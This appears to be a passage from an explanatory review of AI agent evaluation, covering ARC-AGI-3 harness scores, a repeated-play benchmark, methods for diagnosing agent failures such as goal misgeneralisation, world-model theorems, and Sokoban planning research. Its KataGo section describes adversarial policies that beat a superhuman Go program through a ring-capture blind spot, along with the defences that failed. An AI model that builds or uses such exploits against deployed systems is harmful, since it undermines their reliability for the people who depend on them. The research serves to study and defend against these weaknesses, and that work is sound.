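The foundation worked with outside teams before the launch to see how much a harness could help. A team at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search its history of actions and screens. The researchers designed it around three public games, and a model using it solved all three in about as many actions as people took. The foundation then tried harnesses of this kind on the other public games, which the harnesses' builders hadn't seen. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it, but on BP35 it scored 0% either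 way.

The result on TR87 shows that the model could read the grids and choose actions through the ordinary text interface. The foundation also concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. BP35 supports this conclusion, but TR87 doesn't. According to the paper, neither game was among the three that the researchers used to design the harness, which helped enormously on TR87 and not at all on BP35. BP35 may simply be harder, since only 2 of 14 people completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

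Unlike a specially built harness, OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for these games, and the company uses them for all kinds of work. The foundation's objection to hand-built strategies therefore doesn't apply to them, but they make it harder to compare models from different companies. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but found it acceptable if the settings and cost were clear.

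The remaining disagreement is about whether keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested. In the standard harness, a model can preserve its reasoning by writing it in its reply, and the foundation thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to do this. But the human players did not have to forget their reasoning after every move, so letting models retain theirs makes the test more like the human one in this respect. It is also closer to how people use the models in practice.

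### GPT-6 Astra

The foundation now reports results with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These are the best results on the semi-private games with each harness.

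The table brings the main results together.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
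| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took about six months, with the same type of harness and the same set of games. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from a different harness and a different setting for how much the model reasons, not from progress over time.

The next table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning setting.

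| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of new reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance when the harness preserved Astra's earlier reasoning. It had a large effect with the Standard harness, although Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

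Astra also used few actions. In the Provider Adapter run with maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they could win. It now thinks the pattern is closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. By contrast, agents trained from scratch needed thousands or millions of steps to learn simple games.

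People and Astra played under different conditions. People had a time limit and no scratch pad, and they received $5 for each game they completed, which gave them no reason to use fewer actions. Astra could reason at length before every move. Its run with the Standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

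With the Standard harness, Astra chose what to write down for later turns and developed a compact notation for it. In one public game, it recorded its turn number, its position, what it was carrying and the direction it was facing in one short line. In another, it listed the lengths of several mechanisms and the order in which it planned to extend or shorten them. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

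The foundation also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. The human players had no such tools, so these runs measure what the model and its software can do together.

A high score on private games makes it unlikely that Astra had memorised the solutions. Training on many invented games of the same kind is harder to rule out. The foundation had warned about this before the launch. The private games reduce the risk because they share few mechanics with the public ones, but a developer could still imitate the screen format, controls and level structure that both sets have in common.

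The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. In the games, an action always has the same effect and the goal is fixed, unlike in many situations outside a game. The foundation is considering how future tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

### Learning over repeated games

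An ARC-AGI-3 player goes through each game only once, so the test doesn't show whether a second attempt would go better. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 new text games. The player receives a goal and a list of possible actions, but has to discover the rules that determine which actions lead to the goal. Some rules are deliberately strange. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but working hard doesn't.

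Agents played 15 of the games five times in a row and the five hardest ones ten times. They could keep notes or records of earlier attempts, but their networks didn't change. The researchers repeated each series three times, starting with an empty memory each time, and gave the five hardest games half the total weight.

The researchers measured an agent's best score, average score and *learning gain*. Over five attempts, the gain is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two. Over ten attempts, the calculation uses the last three and the first three. For comparison, 21 to 30 college students played each game. The table shows some of the results, with all scores converted to a common scale.

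| Player | Harness | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | None | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | None | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
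| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Both people and agents improved with practice. A control condition confirmed that the agents were using their experience. When the researchers erased the model Kimi K3's memory after every game, its learning gain was 0.3, compared with 16.9 when it kept complete records of its attempts.

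Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players had higher peak scores than any agent. But the first row of the table uses the best score from more than 20 people in each game, while an agent's best score is an average over three series. When the researchers averaged the scores of the best five people in each game, Opus 5.5 and Astra both did better than that average. The most successful agents also had higher average scores than the best people. The results therefore don't show that people in general learn these games better than agents do.

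In games that stayed the same between attempts, people varied their actions more than agents did from one attempt to the next. After a worse attempt, the leading people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often kept using a strategy that partly worked. They did better in games that needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation, partly because they could write programs to check their ideas.

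The harness also affected scores here. OpenCode is a general tool for coding agents, while Claude Code and Codex come from the companies that developed the models. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its best score from 57.0 to 74.3. As in ARC-AGI-3, the harness that produced the higher score wasn't specific to these games.

The best way to store experience depended on the model. Kimi K3 did better with complete records of past attempts than with four methods that turned them into lessons, instructions or procedures. Claude Opus 5 achieved higher best and average scores with two of these methods than with complete records. Such summaries can preserve a mistake. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent failed with a single combination, then added a rule to its instructions that excluded many others, including one that would have worked.

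Knowing a game's rules wasn't always enough to play it well. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 worked out which rooms were safe for each guest. But it assigned guests the first safe room available, which left none for a later guest. On the next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Half the games changed their characters, objects or layout between attempts while keeping the same rules. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per attempt when these details stayed fixed and 2.23 when they changed. Claude Opus 5's rate fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some agents remembered the position of a successful choice on a menu and chose that position again after the menu had changed.

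## What failures show about an agent's reasoning

A failed test shows what an agent did, but several faults could have produced the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a key and open a locked door. In a new room, it walks past the key, goes straight to the door and pushes against it until time runs out. This behaviour has at least five possible explanations.

- *Misperception*: The agent doesn't recognise the key, perhaps because the key has an unfamiliar colour.
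- *A wrong goal*: The agent has learned to reach doors. In training, the key always lay on the way, so the agent picked it up by accident. This would be goal misgeneralisation.
- *No world model*: Nothing in the agent's network represents the fact that the door opens only for an agent with the key.
- *An unused model*: The network contains this information, but the information doesn't affect which action the agent takes.
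- *Too little memory*: The agent saw the key when it entered the room but lost track of it once it was out of view.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can tell these explanations apart with further tests. The tests in the last two rows of the table use a *probe*, a small statistical model trained to predict something about the environment from the activity inside the agent's network.

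| Possible cause | Next test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Give the key its training colour | The agent fetches the key |
| Too little memory | Also keep the whole room in view | The agent fetches the key |
| Wrong goal | Also block the way to the door with a gate that needs the key | The agent fetches the key to reach the door |
| No world model | Train a probe to predict whether the door will open | The probe does no better than guessing |
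| Unused model | Train the same probe, then alter the activity it relies on | The probe works, but altering the activity doesn't change what the agent does |

If a failure has only one cause, these tests can distinguish all five explanations from one another. Restoring the key's colour separates misperception from the other four. Keeping the room in view separates a lack of memory from the remaining three. The gate separates a wrong goal from a missing or unused model, because an agent that heads for doors and knows what keys do has a reason to fetch the key. The probe separates a missing model from an unused one.

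Real results may be less clear, because an agent may have several faults at once and each test can introduce a new difficulty. For example, an agent that trained with a narrow view may respond badly to seeing the whole room. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the agent lacks the information, because a different kind of probe might have found it.

Some earlier experiments were tests of this kind. In AnyGoal, a model given the true positions of objects still did badly when they touched, so misperception was not the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, so a lack of memory explained part of its failure.

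### Importance maps and interventions

Importance maps, which seem to offer a quicker answer, can make a shortcut look like sensible play, as they did in Pong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use these maps, also called saliency maps, to explain agents' behaviour, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong.

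A map that highlights the key just before the agent walks towards it doesn't show that the agent knows it needs the key. The map could look the same if the agent were drawn to bright objects or used the key as a landmark on its way to the door.

In an *intervention*, researchers change something and check whether the agent behaves as an explanation predicts. If they replace the key with an equally bright stone, an agent drawn to bright objects should still walk to it. If they move the key to the other side of the room, an agent that uses it as a landmark should go the wrong way. Atrey and colleagues used this approach to test explanations based on three kinds of map in Atari games. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring what an agent might be doing than for explaining its behaviour.

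Interventions are stronger evidence because they can contradict an explanation. But a large change may create a scene unlike anything in training, as freezing the opponent's paddle did in Pong.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A *causal model* specifies which things affect which others, so an agent can use it to predict what will happen when someone changes one of them from outside, which it couldn't do just by knowing which things usually occur together.

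For example, suppose an agent must choose between a corridor with a gate at the end and a detour. The corridor earns a reward of 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, while the detour always earns 0.5. A lamp is on in 20% of episodes. The gate is shut in 80% of episodes with the lamp on and 10% of those with the lamp off, so it is shut in 24% of all episodes. The agent must choose before it can see the lamp or the gate.

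These figures don't show whether the lamp's circuit controls the gate or the gate's position controls the lamp. The difference matters if someone switches the lamp on by hand and tells the agent.

- If the lamp affects the gate, the gate is now shut 80% of the time. The corridor earns 0.2 on average, so the agent should take the detour.
- If the gate affects the lamp, the gate is still shut only 24% of the time. The corridor earns 0.76 on average, so the agent should take the corridor.

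An agent that has learned only the correlation can't identify the right choice, and if it chooses wrong, it loses 0.3 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose researchers switch the lamp on with probability q and otherwise hold the gate open, and tell the agent q. If switching on the lamp shuts the gate with probability r, the gate is shut with probability qr, and the detour becomes the better choice once qr exceeds 0.5. If the agent switches from the corridor to the detour at q = 0.625, r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the lamp held off gives a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.8, so the lamp must affect the gate.

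If the agent isn't perfect, the model is less exact. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which only places r between about 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the possible error grows in proportion to the regret when it is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The agent must do well under every direct change to the variables that matter, and under random mixtures of these changes. This includes changes to variables it can't observe.
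- The best choice must depend on the environment. If the detour always earned 2, the agent could take it without knowing anything about the lamp or the gate.
- The agent's choice must not affect the variables that determine its reward. This holds for labelling photographs but not for most games, where each move changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases.
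- The result holds for almost all environments, but not for a few that depend on exact coincidences. One exception is a variable that changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

The agent also knows what has changed, as in the example. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to discover the change itself needs at least as much knowledge. The researchers compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

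Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent without an approximate causal model will do badly under some change, but it doesn't imply that an agent that does badly has no model. Similarly, everyone who speaks fluent Japanese knows many Japanese words, but someone who fails a fluency test may know many too. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find good choices, but an agent could have this information and fail to use it.

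### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A second theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that can reliably achieve long enough sequences of goals must have learned a world model, meaning the probability of each possible next state after each action. The environment's rules stay the same, and only the goals vary.

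The proof again relies on the agent's choices. Suppose an agent on a slippery floor tries to move right and succeeds only 70% of the time. Researchers let it choose between two goals for its next ten attempts: succeed at most k times, or succeed more than k times. The agent commits to a goal with its first action, such as pressing one of two buttons. A good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. Researchers can infer from this switch that the probability of success is around 0.7, without examining the floor or the agent's network.

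The theorem limits how far the recovered probability can be from the true one, P:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ = 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

Suppose the agent reaches this standard on sequences of up to 101 subgoals. For an action that works half the time, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. An agent that often fails at long tasks may therefore still need a fairly accurate model. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent may have learned nothing about this event, so it could be competent in general and still fail when something rare happens.

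The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and the best action can stay the same when the probabilities change.

The researchers also tested their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The agents learned from random movements in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They failed completely at some goals at every length of goal sequence tested. The researchers still recovered a world model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is direct evidence that an agent can fail badly at particular tasks and still have learned how its environment works.

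The method can also miss some of what an agent knows. If an agent has a good model but makes mistakes when planning, its choices will reveal less than its network contains, and a probe may find more. The proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information needed to recover a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), makes the same claim for environments that the agent can only partly observe. This matters because many of the tests that agents fail involve hidden information.

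The abilities covered by the two theorems also require different knowledge. By predicting what the lamp and gate will do after each of its own actions, an agent may be able to reach any goal involving them without knowing which affects the other. It needs that knowledge only when someone changes one of them from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent that achieves many different goals in the original Pong could therefore still fail when the opponent stops moving.

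Whether an agent lacks a world model also depends on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is still ambiguous, and that we can even regard a policy as implicitly containing a model. Under a definition that broad, every agent with a policy would have a world model, so the lack of one could never explain a failure. The explanation is useful only if researchers specify which prediction the agent should be able to make.

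### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person. It learned mainly through self-play, using games against itself to train a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches through possible continuations before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

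Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves but had no access to the network's weights. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The researchers fixed this weakness by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the modified version.

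The new adversary used a different strategy. It placed a small group of stones, let KataGo form a ring around them, and then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. But the adversary played poorly in general and lost to a novice on the research team. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won when the program started with nine extra stones.

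This failure happens because KataGo's network misjudges certain positions. Several of the usual explanations fit the failure poorly. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, its training rewards winning, and its search applies the real rules of Go, so it doesn't have to learn what a move does. Misjudging positions is therefore another possible explanation for a failed test, since an agent can predict the result of every move correctly and still not recognise that the resulting position is bad.

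The researchers made small changes to positions to find what KataGo's network was misjudging. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or which groups could survive, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. KataGo had learned to judge whether a group is safe in a way that works in ordinary games but fails when the group forms a ring.

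A neural network can learn to evaluate strange positions if it trains on them. In the games that KataGo lost by passing, its network predicted a win by an average of about 135 points just before KataGo lost by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted their outcomes almost perfectly.

### Why more search did not solve it

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. In practice, it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It uses its network to choose which ones to examine and to judge the resulting positions, so an error in the network also misdirects the search.

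More search helped in some positions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But even with 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games against the fully trained adversary. In five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it chose a losing move even with 1 billion.

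The adversary had adapted to the extra search. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the danger.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

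| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, so the win rates don't show which defence was best.

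KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The defended program no longer lost to the original adversary, but it lost to a slightly different ring attack. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the organisation FAR.AI, reports that this adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched more, using 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits by exploiting a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

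In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against. But this didn't protect it against the next one, even though the ring attacks looked similar to people. It had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they had in common.

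The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's small filters might make it hard to judge large rings, so the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program was equally vulnerable to a ring attack, so convolutional networks don't seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same weakness, and neither side learns to exploit or avoid it.

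These results cover networks up to May 2024. The KataGo project has since released newer ones on its website, including a strong network in March 2026 trained with a new algorithm. The 2024 results can't show whether the newer networks have the same weakness.

The attacks show that KataGo can get superhuman results without a fully general concept of when a group is safe. A person who has learned that concept can apply it to a ring of stones without first losing hundreds of games that involve one. The attacks don't measure how often KataGo misjudges positions in ordinary play, because the adversaries were trained to produce its mistakes.

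### Planning inside a model-free agent

KataGo fails even though its designers gave it a search procedure. Conversely, an agent without built-in planning can learn to plan. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player has to think ahead because boxes can't be pulled, and pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network with memory that had learned the game from reward. They found that its internal activity represented a plan, which predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance and became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. This representation causally influenced what the agent did.

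The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before it had to commit to a push. Training had rewarded this behaviour, although it could have looked like confusion to someone who saw only the moves. The researchers then used what they had learned to extend the trained network to much larger puzzles than it had practised. The network needed this help to handle the larger puzzles, but its way of representing plans still worked on them.

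*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network builds its plans. The network stores several grids of numbers, each associated with a direction. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The network's filters then extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which keep routes from passing through the obstacles.

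For example, suppose a box is on square 3 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The network can extend the route forwards from 3 to 4 and backwards from 6 to 5, until the two parts meet. To do this, the filters must encode how each push changes a box's position. The agent had therefore learned part of a world model, although its training was model-free. Richens and colleagues also cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that model-free agents may learn to plan.

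Editing a network's internal activity can show whether the network uses the information represented there. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for boards outside its training data. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it might have detected information that the model never used.

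This evidence is detailed but narrow. Sokoban and Othello have simple rules and small boards, and the researchers have explained only part of how the Sokoban network works. Large language models are harder to study this way, although some, such as GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3, write notes that people can read. But a model may write a sensible note without relying on it. Researchers could test this by changing one fact in the note and checking whether the model's next moves change to match.
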